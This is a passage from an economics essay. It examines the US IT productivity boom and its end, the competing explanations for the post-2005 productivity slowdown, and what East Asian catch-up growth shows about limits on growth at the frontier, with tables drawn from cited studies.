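| Everything else | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
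| Total | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

Making and buying IT account for about half of the speed-up and a little more than half of the slowdown. Most of the rest comes from TFP outside the IT industries, where retail and wholesale trade were important. Shops used scanners to track stock, and better records let them order and deliver goods with less labour.

Economists disagree about how much of this was due to computers. Some give more credit to competition among retailers and to better management, with scanners as one tool among several. The question is harder for the years after 2000, when the contributions from making and using IT both declined but output per hour kept growing fast until about 2004. Either firms were benefiting from computers they had bought earlier, or something else was raising productivity.

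The split also depends on the accounting method. Under Jones's method, which counts capital only relative to output, TFP accounts for the whole late-1990s speed-up. Oliner and Sichel attribute far more of it to investment because they count firms' computer purchases as a separate cause.

### When it ended

*Productivity and Potential Output before, during, and after the Great Recession* (Fernald, 2015) dates the productivity slowdown to around 2004, several years before the recession, which rules out the recession as the original cause. The slowdown was concentrated in industries that produce IT or use it intensively, the same ones that had led the revival. The pattern across industries and states did not fit the alternative explanation that growth had been a by-product of the housing and finance boom.

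Fernald concludes that productivity growth returned to normal after nearly a decade of exceptional gains from IT. His estimate of the new trend is close to the rate of 1973–1995. The industries that slowed down match those that had sped up, which is good evidence that the revival had ended, though it doesn't explain why the extra gains from computers stopped. Economists have proposed several other causes for the persistent weakness.

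Experts did not recognise the slowdown quickly. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the country was living through perhaps a once-in-a-century event, and the figures for the next eight years seemed to support him. In 2008, four years after Fernald's date for the slowdown, Jorgenson and colleagues projected productivity growth of about 2.4 percent a year for the next decade. Growth between 2005 and 2015 averaged 1.3 percent, according to Syverson.

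### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics may have misjudged the size and timing of the gains, because firms that adopt a new technology also spend heavily on redesigning jobs, training people and writing procedures. National accountants count the labour that goes into this work as an input but mostly don't count the redesigned business as an output.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. For three years, two of them stop making units and reorganise the business around new software. Measured output falls to 98 units a year, so productivity appears to drop by 2 percent, although all 100 workers are doing something useful. When the reorganisation is finished, the two return to production and the firm makes 104 units a year, so productivity appears to jump by 6 percent. Part of that jump is a return on three years of work that nobody recorded as investment.

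*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how general-purpose technologies distort measured productivity. Official figures understate productivity growth while unrecorded investment is building up, and overstate it later, when firms benefit from capital that the accounts don't include. On a chart, measured productivity relative to true productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

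Estimates for the United States by Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't fit neatly with the view that the slow growth before 1995 was the dip and the revival was the rise. In a 2018 draft, after counting unrecorded investment related to research, software and hardware, they put the level of TFP 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. They describe the effect for software as substantial and ongoing. Because the overall gap was still widening in 2017, the economy as a whole was still in the phase where official figures understate growth.

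The adjustment also explains little of the slowdown after 2004. It rises from 11.3 to 15.9 percent over 13 years, which adds about 0.3 points a year to TFP growth, while growth in output per hour had fallen by 1.5 points. The adjusted slowdown would be smaller than the official one only if the accounts had missed less than 0.3 points a year during the revival. That seems unlikely, because firms were investing in computers and software faster than ever. Counting the missing investment therefore probably makes the revival larger and the slowdown slightly steeper.

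### The possibility of a second wave

Electrification raised productivity in two bursts. Syverson (2013), in *Will History Repeat Itself*, compared output per hour in the electrification and computer eras. Both eras began with about 25 years of slow growth, followed by roughly a decade of fast growth and then a slowdown. In the electrification era, growth accelerated again in the 1930s. Philippon's test shows a lasting increase in the yearly gain in TFP at about the same time.

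A technology might raise productivity in waves. Syverson (2018) gives two causes of delay. Firms need time to accumulate enough of the new equipment to affect the whole economy, and someone has to invent, build and install whatever else the equipment needs. If these additional inventions arrive in groups, so will the gains. He also points out that productivity growth in one period is a poor predictor of growth in the next, so a slow decade is not evidence that the technology is exhausted.

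Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, find that electricity spread to more of the economy than IT did, but that IT seems the more revolutionary technology. The productivity slowdown was also deeper in the computer age. They were optimistic because IT was still spreading and its price was still falling steeply.

Growth since 2013 is evidence against a close parallel between computing and electrification. The slowdown during electrification lasted less than ten years. If computing had followed the same timing, a second acceleration would have begun soon after Syverson wrote, but GDP per person has grown at about its historical average since 2014. A second wave could still come, and AI may turn out to be one, but we can't predict when by comparing two technologies. If the analogy allows a delay of any length, no evidence could refute it.

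### A decade of faster growth and the long-run trend

The revival fits Hanson's expectation that a new technology usually raises growth only until it has spread through the economy. It also fits the "business as usual" scenario, in which each invention mainly keeps growth from falling. Without IT, output per hour in the table would have grown by about 1.6 percent a year between 1995 and 2004, and by less than 1 percent both before and after. This calculation is rough, because firms would have spent the money on something else, but it suggests that IT did more to keep growth from falling than to raise it above its historical rate.

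The revival gives less support to the idea that growth naturally returns to 2 percent. When it ended, productivity growth went back to the slow pace of 1973–1995, not the faster pace before 1973, and income per person has since fallen well below a 2 percent trend. If the end of the revival was a return to normal, then the normal rate has been low for most of the past half-century.

The revival is consistent with Davidson's theory of an interrupted acceleration. Computers became cheaper and more numerous in the 1990s, but people still had to run them and think of new uses for them, so the theory predicts only a limited gain. For the same reason, the revival provides no evidence about what would happen if machines replaced people entirely. It does weaken the simpler argument that very rapid improvement in a technology will make the whole economy accelerate.

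The semi-endogenous theory predicts a slowdown that takes decades. Growth in output per hour rose by 1.3 percentage points around 1995 and fell by about as much around 2004, but research effort did not change so abruptly. A decline of a few hundredths of a point a year could have been under way throughout, and these swings would have hidden it. The swings also explain why the additive model briefly lost ground to the exponential one in the 2000s, before slower growth put the additive model ahead again.

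## Why productivity growth slowed after 2005

The end of the computer boom explains part of the American slowdown. It explains less of the slowdown in France, Germany and Britain, which began at about the same time but followed no obvious revival in growth. Economists have suggested many other causes. Some would lower growth permanently and others would wear off, so how far we should trust the 2 percent trend depends on which are right.

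### How much output went missing

*Why is productivity slowing down?* (Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues, 2022) compares growth in output per hour in five rich countries before and after 2005. The table gives the results in percentage points a year and splits each slowdown into the parts due to TFP, capital per hour worked, and the skills and make-up of the workforce. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the output lost by the final year as a percentage of actual GDP per person.

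| Country | Growth 1996–2005 | Growth 2006–2017 | Slowdown | TFP | Capital | Workforce | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.62 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 21 percent |
| Britain | 2.21 | 0.45 | 1.75 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 23 percent |
| France | 1.65 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.07 | −0.09 | 13 percent |
| Germany | 1.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 12 percent |
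| Japan | 1.68 | 0.85 | 0.82 | −0.02 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 9 percent |

American output per hour grew 1.61 percentage points a year slower than before over the 12 years to 2017. GDP per person was about $59,000 in 2017, and would have been about $71,600 if output per hour had kept growing at its earlier rate and nothing else had changed. The American figures start in 1998, and the Japanese figures end in 2015.

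That comparison treats the boom years as normal. Compared with the 1973–1995 growth rate of 1.5 percent a year, the loss by 2017 is about 6 percent instead of 21 percent. The loss is even smaller in the official figures for the business sector, where growth after 2005 was 1.3 percent a year.

A return to normal explains less of the slowdown after 2005 in the other countries. The end of catch-up growth can't explain it, because Goldin and colleagues find that the five countries were no longer converging between 1996 and 2005. They also find that productivity growth in all five during the slowdown was generally lower than at any time in the twentieth century.

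Statisticians may be missing some output, but far too little to explain the slowdown. Official figures tend to overstate inflation when products are new or improving, and so understate growth. Goldin and colleagues put the total American measurement error at about 1.0 percentage point a year around 2000 and 1.2 points around 2010. Only the 0.2-point increase can help explain the slowdown, and it accounts for about 13 percent of it. For computers, software and communications equipment, estimates based on a 2016 paper by David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf imply that the error shrank, mainly because investment in hardware fell as a share of GDP. Free services such as search engines also bring benefits that GDP is not meant to include. Chad Syverson reviewed estimates of those benefits in 2017 and concluded that they were unlikely to be as large as the output lost to the slowdown.

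The outlook for growth depends on what caused the slowdown. If growth falls from 2 percent to 1 percent for 15 years, income ends up about 14 percent below its old path. If the cause is permanent, growth stays at 1 percent and the gap keeps widening. If the cause was a one-time loss, growth returns to 2 percent and the gap stays at 14 percent. If the gains were only delayed, growth rises above 2 percent until the gap closes, which would take another 15 years at 3 percent. The data for the first 15 years look the same in all three cases. The slowdown may also have been a return to the usual rate after a temporary gain raised growth before 2005.

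### Weak investment and demand after 2008

The recession of 2007–09 is an obvious possible cause. Customers bought less, so firms had less reason to expand, and lenders became more cautious. When firms buy less new equipment, output per hour grows more slowly. In a 2015 study of 22 advanced economies, Bussière and colleagues attributed more than four-fifths of the fall in business investment to lower expected demand. Goldin and colleagues attribute half of the American slowdown in capital per hour, or 0.35 percentage points a year, to the crisis, but they say the split is rough.

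The timing doesn't fit, however. In *The Disappointing Recovery of Output after 2009*, Fernald, Hall and colleagues (2017) separated the effects of the recession from changes that would have happened anyway. They used Okun's law, a fairly regular relationship between unemployment and output, and estimated that business output per person rises by about 2 percent when unemployment falls by one percentage point. A deep recession should therefore be followed by fast growth as people go back to work.

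Business output per person grew by 1.7 percent a year between mid-2009 and mid-2016. Excluding the effect of falling unemployment, it grew by less than 0.3 percent a year, compared with 2.1 percent in the three previous recoveries. Over seven years the shortfall added up to 13.5 percent of output. Slow growth in total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for about 7 points of this, and falling labour force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, accounts for another 6.

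Slow TFP growth and falling labor force participation both began before the recession. Fernald and colleagues found a break in TFP growth in early 2006, and methods that don't assume a sudden break put the slowdown even earlier. Official forecasters predicted in 2006 that participation would fall as the baby-boom generation retired. Hall, Stock and Watson (2018), in *The Disappointing Recovery in U.S. Output after 2009*, conclude that policy changes since 2009 were not to blame either. Professional forecasters missed both problems during the recovery and repeatedly predicted too much output growth, even though they were too pessimistic about unemployment.

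Capital explains 44 percent of the American slowdown in Goldin and colleagues' accounting but almost none of it in Fernald and colleagues', mostly because Fernald and colleagues, like Jones, count capital only relative to output. By that method, if capital's share of income is one third, a TFP slowdown of 0.91 points accounts for about 1.4 points of the slowdown in output per hour, or 85 percent of the total. Weak investment by itself therefore explains little of the slowdown in the United States. In Japan, where the same data show no TFP slowdown, investment seems to have been the main problem.

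Still, American investment was probably weaker than it should have been. If growth slows and the investment rate stays the same, the ratio of capital to output should rise. For example, if a country invests 24 percent of its output and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, its capital settles at 3 times annual output when the economy grows at 3 percent, and at 3.4 times when it grows at 2 percent. But by 2016 the American ratio had only returned to its previous trend. Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon blame rising market power, because a firm with little competition can earn more by limiting its output. Lewis Alexander and Janice Eberly point to factories moving abroad. Neither explanation is obviously connected to the recession.

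The recession's effects seem to have been long but mostly temporary. Cuts in government spending prolonged them, and the lost output was very large. By 2016, unemployment was back to normal but trend growth was still slow, so more demand could not have restored most of the missing growth.

### The exhaustion of great inventions

The economist Robert Gordon makes the best-known argument that growth has slowed for good. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine in the late nineteenth century, and antibiotics later, transformed homes, work, transport and health. Each raised living standards enormously, but only once. After a city has installed clean running water, for example, it can't repeat that gain.

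Gordon thinks inventions since 1970 have mostly affected entertainment, communication and information. Progress in food, clothing, housing, transport and working conditions has slowed. He also thinks firms had collected most of the gains from digital technology by the early 2000s, by which time they had automated much of their manufacturing, retailing, logistics and finance.

The end of the computer boom explains the timing of the slowdown better than a gradual decline in innovation would. The industry figures also support this explanation. Manufacturing accounts for 47 percent of the American slowdown, and wholesale and retail trade for another 27 percent. Productivity in those industries had accelerated during the boom.

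Gordon adds four "headwinds" that would slow the growth of ordinary people's incomes even if innovation continued at its recent pace: rising inequality, the levelling-off of schooling, an ageing population and government debt. He forecast that output per hour would grow by 1.2 percent a year between 2015 and 2040, but that GDP per person would grow by only 0.8 percent because a smaller share of people would be working. He expected the median person's income after tax to grow by just 0.3 percent a year, because of inequality and the taxes or spending cuts needed to control the debt.

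Growth has so far been much faster than Gordon forecast. GDP per person grew by 1.9 percent a year between 2014 and 2025, so it would have to barely grow until 2040 for his 25-year average to be right. Output per hour also grew quickly for a time. *The Future of U.S. Productivity*, by Çakır Melek and Gallin, reports growth of 2.6 percent a year from mid-2023 to late 2024. Gordon's forecast now looks too low, though ten years of growth can't refute a claim about a century of inventions.

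It is also hard to judge a technology before people have finished finding uses for it. Erik Brynjolfsson and others think digital technology and AI are still at an early stage and that the gains will come once firms have reorganised, which would make the slowdown temporary. Goldin and colleagues find this explanation plausible but unproven. They note that when earlier general-purpose technologies arrived, new firms and mergers became more common and interest rates rose. In the years they studied, by contrast, both the rate at which new firms appeared and interest rates had fallen.

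They don't estimate how much of the slowdown is due to weaker inventions, because nobody has a good measure of an invention's quality apart from the growth it produces. Growth would also slow if research got harder with each advance, but researchers have had that problem for decades, so it can't easily explain a sudden change around 2005.

### Slower spread from leading firms to others

Average productivity can stagnate even if the best firms keep improving, because it also depends on how quickly other firms copy them. Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal compared the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry with the rest, using data from 24 rich countries between 1997 and 2014. The leaders were three to four times as productive, and the gap widened after 2001, especially in services.

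The gap between the top firms and the rest can widen even if nothing has changed, because random rises and falls in each firm's productivity will carry some firms further ahead over time. The three researchers therefore measured how fast firms below the top caught up, given how far behind they were, and found that these firms were catching up more slowly than before. Industries where the gap widened more also had slower productivity growth. Their estimate implies that the average widening lowered TFP growth by 0.6 percentage points a year.

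Slower copying could produce such an effect. Suppose the leaders improve by 2 percent a year and everyone else uses the methods the leaders had 10 years earlier. While the delay stays at 10 years, the followers also improve by 2 percent a year. If it grows to 20 years over two decades, they improve by only 1 percent a year during that time. If the delay then stays at 20 years, their growth returns to 2 percent, but they remain about 18 percent below where they would have been if the delay had stayed at 10 years.

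Slower copying is therefore mainly a one-time loss. In principle, it is also among the easiest losses to reverse, because the better methods already exist. If the delay shrank back to 10 years, the followers would make up the loss.

The weakness of this explanation is again its timing. Most of the fall in catch-up rates came before the financial crisis, and the gap grew faster before the crisis than after it. Slower copying may have held growth down in both periods, but that doesn't explain why growth was lower in the second.

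Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates used a model in which leading firms and laggards compete through innovation. They tested four possible causes of the fall in new business activity and the growing advantage of large firms: changes in taxes, research subsidies, the cost of entering a market, and the ease with which laggards learn from leaders. Slower learning fitted best. They also found that the most innovative 1 percent of firms create and buy a much larger share of patents than before, and suggested that firms may be using patents to keep rivals from copying them. The evidence for slower learning is not conclusive, because they compared it with only the three other causes in the model.

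### Concentration and falling entry

New firms contribute to growth by bringing in new methods and taking workers and customers from less productive rivals. In the United States, firms up to five years old employ less than a fifth of workers but account for half of growth, according to a 2021 study by Peter Klenow and Huiyu Li. Across 18 mostly rich countries, the rate at which new firms appear fell by several percentage points between 2000 and 2015. At the same time, the largest firms' share of sales rose in most industries.

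Philippe Aghion and co-authors explain the boom and the slowdown with one mechanism. Information technology made it cheaper to run a large firm, so the most efficient firms expanded into more markets. Productivity rose quickly as they replaced weaker competitors. But eventually they faced other efficient firms in nearly every market. Beating these rivals was harder and less profitable, so firms had less reason to innovate, and growth fell.

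Moving workers to more efficient firms can raise productivity for a while. If 50 workers in an efficient firm make 200 units each and 50 in an inefficient firm make 100 each, they make 15,000 units in total. Moving ten workers to the efficient firm raises the total to 16,000, even though output per worker at each firm stays the same. These gains end when there are no more workers to move.

David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi estimated that this kind of improvement accounted for about half of American TFP growth in 1997–2014. Using their data, Goldin and colleagues found that its contribution to annual TFP growth was lower after 2005 than before by 0.06, 0.41 or 0.66 percentage points, depending on how one estimates firms' markups (how far their prices exceed their costs). The average is 0.38 points, or 23 percent of the slowdown in output per hour, but the range is too wide for much confidence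 in that figure.

It is also unclear whether concentration is harmful. Sharat Ganapati found that American industries that became more concentrated tended to have faster productivity growth, and he saw no sign that this had changed recently. Other researchers found that concentration had been good for productivity in the 1990s but not since. Concentration can rise nationally while local competition increases, for example when a national chain opens a shop in a town that had only one.

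The fall in firm entry has a benign explanation too, since the economy needs fewer new firms when the workforce grows more slowly. Entry has also been falling since the late 1980s, both during the productivity boom and after it.

Long-run growth depends on which part of Aghion's explanation matters more. If growth fell because the gains from reallocating workers ran out, it has only returned to its usual rate. If it fell because firms now have less reason to innovate, it could stay low until competition policy or new technology changes their incentives.

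### Services, ageing and schooling

In *Fully Grown* (2020), Dietrich Vollrath argues that slower American growth is largely a result of success. Richer people spend more of their income on services such as health care, where productivity is hard to raise. They also live longer and have fewer children, so a smaller share of the population works. Schooling is also levelling off.

The shift to services lowers productivity growth over decades, so it can't have halved growth around 2005. If productivity grows by 3 percent a year in manufacturing and 1 percent in services, average growth is 2 percent when people spend half their money on each, and 1.6 percent when they spend 70 percent on services. Goldin and colleagues find that changes in the relative size of industries explain only 1 percent of the American slowdown, though they put the figure at 43 percent for Germany, a result they didn't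 find in other studies. Slower growth in workers' skills explains none of the American slowdown, partly because many less skilled workers lost their jobs in the recession, which raised the average skill of those still working.

These objections apply to output per hour, but Vollrath mostly writes about output per person, where his argument is much stronger. Falling participation accounts for almost half of the 13.5 percent shortfall that Fernald and colleagues measured. The participation rate fell by 1.8 percentage points between 2010 and 2016, and changes in the make-up of the population account for two-thirds of that fall. Ageing would have reduced participation further if older people had not also become better educated, since educated people tend to retire later.

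A fall in participation lowers growth only while it continues. If the share of people in work drops by 5 percent and then stabilises, GDP per person ends up 5 percent lower but can grow as fast as before. But when schooling stops rising, the economy permanently loses a source of growth. Neither change is likely to reverse, and Vollrath sees little reason to want a reversal, since people chose longer lives, smaller families and more services.

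### Comparing the sizes

The next table lists Goldin and colleagues' estimates for the United States, with a judgement about what each would mean for long-run growth. It includes two causes not discussed so far. Firms' spending on software, design, training and better organisation grew more slowly after 2005, which probably left fewer ideas for other firms to copy. World trade also grew more slowly, after a period in which China's rise and the fall of communism had let firms move each stage of production to wherever it was cheapest.

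| Cause | Percentage points a year | Plausible share of the slowdown | Likely long-run effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, due to the crisis | 0.35 | 11–33 percent | delay or one-time loss |
| Investment, due to longer trends | 0.35 | 11–33 percent | one-time loss |
| Less efficient division of work among firms | 0.38 | 3–41 percent | end of a temporary gain |
| Fewer ideas to copy from other firms | 0.28 | 0–25 percent | delay, if spending recovers |
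| Mismeasurement | 0.21 | 0–25 percent | none |
| Slower growth in trade | 0.13 | 0–16 percent | end of a temporary gain |
| Workforce skills | −0.01 | −10–22 percent | lower rate, if schooling stops rising |
| Total | 1.70 | 15–195 percent | |

The total is slightly more than the whole slowdown of 1.61 points, but the estimates overlap, so they don't rule out weaker inventions as a cause. Part of the fall in investment, for example, is a response to slower TFP growth, whatever caused that. The same approach also fails for other countries. It implies a slowdown only about half as large as the actual one in France and two and a half times as large in Japan, so the close match for the United States is probably partly luck.

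Goldin and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are uncertain. They are explaining the difference between two averages, each covering about ten noisy years, and their lowest estimates add up to 15 percent of the slowdown while their highest add up to 195 percent. The table is more useful for ruling out single causes than for ranking them. No cause in it accounts for more than about a quarter of the slowdown, and none of the plausible ranges reaches half.

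### Whether the slowdown breaks the trend

Even the lower estimates of American productivity growth since 2005 are within about half a percentage point of the rate between 1973 and 1995. That earlier slow period lasted more than 20 years and ended in a revival, so slow growth after 2005 is weak evidence that the United States has left its long-run growth path.

GDP per person grew by 1.8 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 but by less than 1.3 percent a year from 2007 to 2025. Much of that slowdown probably comes from changes in labor force participation, because women were entering paid work in large numbers in the earlier period and baby boomers were retiring in the later one.

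Productivity growth since 2005 has resembled that of 1973–1995, so slow growth has been the rule since 1973 and the computer boom the exception. This weakens the case for expecting 2 percent growth to continue. It fits theories in which growth gradually fades, although neither Jones's theory nor Philippon's predicts a sharp drop around 2005. These theories fit Europe better because productivity growth there has declined over a longer period, but part of that decline reflects the end of catch-up growth.

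The causes in the table also give little reason to expect US income to return to its old path. Few of the larger ones are clearly delays, which faster growth could later make up for. Most are one-time losses or the end of temporary gains, after which growth can recover but income stays below that path.

Population change lowered labor force participation by about 0.3 percent a year between 2010 and 2016. This drag should ease in the early 2030s, once most of the baby boomers have retired. GDP per person could then grow up to 0.3 percentage points faster without any improvement in productivity, which forecasters could easily mistake for the start of a new boom.

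## What catch-up growth shows about the limit on frontier growth

While growth in rich countries was slowing, income per person in China was rising by more than 8 percent a year. No frontier economy has come close to that rate for long, but several poorer ones have. The table gives the best-known cases from Pritchett and Summers (2014), *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, which lists every spell of growth above 6 percent a year up to 2010.

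| Economy | Spell | Growth of GDP per person, percent a year | Growth in the next spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–1970 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| South Korea | 1962–1982 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| South Korea | 1982–1991 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Taiwan | 1962–1994 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Singapore | 1968–1980 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| China | 1977–1991 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| China | 1991–2010 | 8.6 | (data end in 2010) |

The fastest growth in Jones's American figures is about 2.5 percent a year, in 1950–1973 and again in the late 1990s.

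Not all the Asian booms lasted decades. Japan's growth stayed above 6 percent for only 11 years and Singapore's for 12, though Singapore then grew by 4.2 percent a year for another 30. But the longest booms made people much richer. Sarel (1995), in *Growth in East Asia*, calculates that the average Korean in 1990 was 638 percent richer than their parents had been in 1960, compared with 72 percent for the average person outside Asia.

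### Building faster than 2 percent requires

To grow by 7 percent a year for 30 years, Korea had to build factories, roads and apartment blocks, move millions of people from farms to cities, and train them for new jobs. An economy growing at 2 percent does the same kinds of things at less than a third of the speed. If the speed of building and retraining had limited American growth to 2 percent, it is hard to see how Korea could have grown so fast.

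A Korean firm could buy foreign machines and hire people who knew how to run them, while an American firm that already used the best methods had to wait for someone to invent better ones. On this argument, growth at the frontier is limited by how fast new technology arrives, and the rest of the economy could keep up if it arrived much faster.

Countries that industrialised later also grew faster, as the argument predicts, because they had more to copy. The United States took about 40 years to double its 1870 income, while Taiwan doubled its income about every ten years during its boom. The economists Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott compared many countries and found that the later a country reached a given income, the less time it generally took to double it.

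### Workers, schooling and machines

*The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young 1994, published in final form in 1995) found that most of this fast growth came from adding workers, schooling and equipment. Most economists had assumed that it must involve exceptional gains in productivity.

Singapore is the extreme case. Its GDP per person grew by 6.6 percent a year between 1966 and 1990. Over the same period, the share of the population in work rose from 27 to 51 percent, as birth rates fell and more women took jobs. This increase accounts for 2.6 points of the annual growth. The share of workers with any secondary schooling rose from 16 to 66 percent. Investment rose from 11 percent of GDP in 1960 to 47 percent in 1984.

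Total output grew by 8.5 percent a year, capital by 11.5 percent and skill-adjusted labour by 5.7 percent. Capital earned 53 percent of income and labour 47 percent, so growth accounting gives:

TFP growth = 8.5 − 0.53 × 11.5 − 0.47 × 5.7 ≈ −0.3 percent a year

In other words, Singapore became several times richer without getting any more output from a given amount of labour and capital.

The other three economies did better. The next table also includes results from *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* (Hsieh 2002), which measured TFP in a different way. The GDP figures are Young's and start in 1966. The TFP figures cover roughly 1970 to 1990 and come from a comparison by Fernald and Neiman (2011), who use Young's later estimates. All figures are in percent per year.

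| Economy | GDP per person | GDP per worker | TFP (Young) | TFP (Hsieh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 5.7 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 6.6 | 4.0 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| South Korea | 6.9 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Taiwan | 6.8 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Young's TFP growth figures are respectable but not exceptional. For comparison, he cites estimates of 4.1 percent a year for Japan between 1952 and 1973, 3.7 percent for West Germany over nearly the same period and 1.4 percent for the United States. Hahn and Kim (2000), in *Sources of East Asian Growth*, similarly find that East Asian TFP growth was moderate compared with rich countries but high compared with other developing regions. Kim and Lau, whose breakdown appears in *Economic Growth in East Asia*, attribute between 48 and 72 percent of growth in the four economies to capital, compared with 24 percent in the United States.

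These results weaken the simplest version of the argument, that poorer countries grow fast because they adopt technology fast. Singapore's boom shows how much an economy can grow by catching up in equipment and skills. A frontier country can grow much less this way because it already has the equipment, and most of its adults already work and have been to school.

But the results support the claim about building. Korea's non-farm capital grew nearly 14 percent a year for 24 years. Technology also looks more important in most of these economies under Jones's method, which counts capital only relative to output. Applied to Young's data, the method attributes to TFP 2.4 points of the 4.0 percent annual growth in Korea's non-farm output per skill-adjusted worker, and 3.7 of 4.1 points in Hong Kong. TFP's contribution in Singapore is still negative.

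### The dispute over Singapore

All income goes either to workers or to the owners of capital. If an economy gets more output from the same inputs, workers must be earning more per hour or owners more per machine. Hsieh therefore measured TFP growth from the growth of wages and of the return on capital, weighted by their shares of income. With perfect data, this gives the same answer as Young's method.

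Young's figures for Singapore show capital growing about 3 percent a year faster than output, while capital's share of income hardly changed. The return on each unit of capital should therefore have halved in 24 years, but Hsieh found that actual returns had stayed constant. He concluded that total factor productivity (TFP) had grown over 2 percentage points a year faster than Young's method implied, and that taxes, subsidies, financial controls and changes in risk could not explain the discrepancy.

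Fernald and Neiman think they can explain why Hsieh's and Young's results differ. Singapore's government gave some firms, many of them foreign, cheap finance and tax breaks, and Hsieh's returns describe only the firms that didn't get this help. Monopoly profits were also shrinking relative to capital, which lowered the return implied by the national accounts. After allowing for both, they find that technology growth was slightly negative, close to Young's result. Output in the favoured sector grew by nearly 10 percent a year for two decades even though its technology got worse.

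Their estimate is pieced together from incomplete data, but it makes Young's view of Singapore more convincing than Hsieh's. Hsieh's figure for Taiwan is also well above Young's, and the same explanation doesn't account for a gap that large. If Hsieh is right about Taiwan, its TFP growth was close to that of post-war Germany or Japan, but still only about half of Taiwan's growth in income per person.

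### How growth slows as the gap closes

A simple formula describes the advantage of being behind. Suppose the frontier grows at 2 percent, and every other country grows at

growth = 2 percent + 0.02 × ln(frontier income ÷ own income)

Under this rule, a country at a tenth of frontier income grows by 6.6 percent a year, which is the frontier's 2 percent plus twice the natural logarithm of 10, or 4.6 points. A country at half of frontier income grows by 3.4 percent. Robert Lucas used a similar rule in a model published in 2000, in which countries start to industrialise at different dates. The table follows a country that starts at a tenth of frontier income.

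| Years after the start | Income as a share of the frontier's | Growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 percent | 6.6 |
| 35 | 32 percent | 4.3 |
| 70 | 57 percent | 3.1 |
| 105 | 75 percent | 2.6 |

Under the formula, growth slows steadily as an economy catches up, even when nothing goes wrong. Korea and Taiwan followed roughly this path, though they grew faster at first. Japan closed the gap much faster than the formula suggests. Its income was already about a third of the American level in 1960, according to Angus Maddison's estimates, so the formula would give it growth of about 4 percent a year, but it grew by 9 percent.

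Most poor countries, however, close the gap with the frontier much more slowly or not at all. The 0.02 is roughly what economists find when they compare countries with similar schooling, institutions and policies. Pritchett and Summers adjust only for each country's earlier growth. In their data for 2000–2010 the number is 0.006, so being at a tenth of frontier income adds only 1.4 percentage points to annual growth. In the 1990s, richer countries if anything grew slightly faster than poorer ones.

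Access to better technology is not enough for fast growth. Most of the world could have copied the same machines and methods that Korea did, but most of it grew far more slowly.

### Fast growth rarely lasts

Pritchett and Summers call regression to the mean the most robust fact about growth. If a country grows 5 percentage points faster than average in one decade, the best forecast for its growth in the next is only about 1.5 points above average. A country's growth in the 1970s is essentially no help in predicting its growth in the 2000s.

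Spells of growth above 6 percent show the same thing. Of the 28 in the data, 21 had ended by 2010, 19 of them in a slowdown. The median spell lasted nine years, although the method counts only spells of at least eight. Afterwards, growth typically fell to 2.1 percent, almost exactly the world average. China's boom was the longest on record. It had lasted 33 years by 2010 and was still going.

Most of these countries had not closed the gap. Ecuador's income per person grew by 6.6 percent a year from 1970 to 1978 and then shrank slightly. Brazil's grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980 and hardly at all over the next 22 years. Debt, politics or bad luck can end a boom long before a country runs out of things to copy. That counts against the idea that the supply of new technology is the only limit on an economy's growth.

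Pritchett and Summers's regressions predicted that China's per-person growth would be 5.0 percent a year from 2013 to 2023, while simple extrapolation gave 9.7 percent. The actual rate was between 5 and 6 percent, according to China's official figures. The forecast was good, even though the only data about China it used were the country's income and recent growth. For the following decade, the same method predicts 3.3 percent a year.

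They also suggest that frontier growth is easy to forecast because it is close to the average for all countries. Extending Denmark's growth rate of 1890–1916 would have predicted its income in 2010 to within about 1 percent. But Denmark was already growing at 1.9 percent, close to that average, so assuming that its growth rate would continue gave the same answer as assuming that it would move to the average. The forecast would have been accurate even if growth rates had no persistence at all.

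Nearly every boom so far has faded, which is a reasonable ground for doubting that AI will bring a lasting acceleration. But this record is less relevant than it looks, because regression to the mean describes countries moving above and below a common average, and a new technology that every country could use might raise the average itself. The average has risen before, since 2 percent growth would have been an extraordinary boom in 1700.

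### Copying and inventing

The argument from catch-up growth depends on separating the invention of a technology from learning how to use it. The two are separate for a country that copies, because other people have already found out what works, but not at the frontier. American factories had electric motors for decades before their owners learned to redesign the buildings around them, while a Korean firm in 1970 could start with the finished design.

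Rapid building in Korea shows that construction and training can go fast once people know what to build, but it is little evidence of how long they take to work that out. If working it out is the slow part, firms might still take decades to benefit even if inventions arrived twice as fast.

There is also much catching up left to do inside rich countries. The productivity gap between the leading firms in an industry and the rest is about as wide as the income gap between the United States and Japan in 1960, but the other firms aren't closing it as fast as Japan did. Some of the gap reflects market power or luck, which other firms can't copy. But if a shortage of new technology were the only limit on growth, ordinary firms in rich countries should be growing faster than they are.

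East Asia also had advantages that a frontier economy would lack. It bought much of its best machinery from richer countries, sold them much of what it made, and drew workers out of farming. In Korea, the number of manufacturing workers grew by 6.3 percent a year for 24 years. The United States has few farm workers left to move, so growth on that scale would need another source of labour, which Davidson expects AI to provide.

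### From 10 percent to 30 percent

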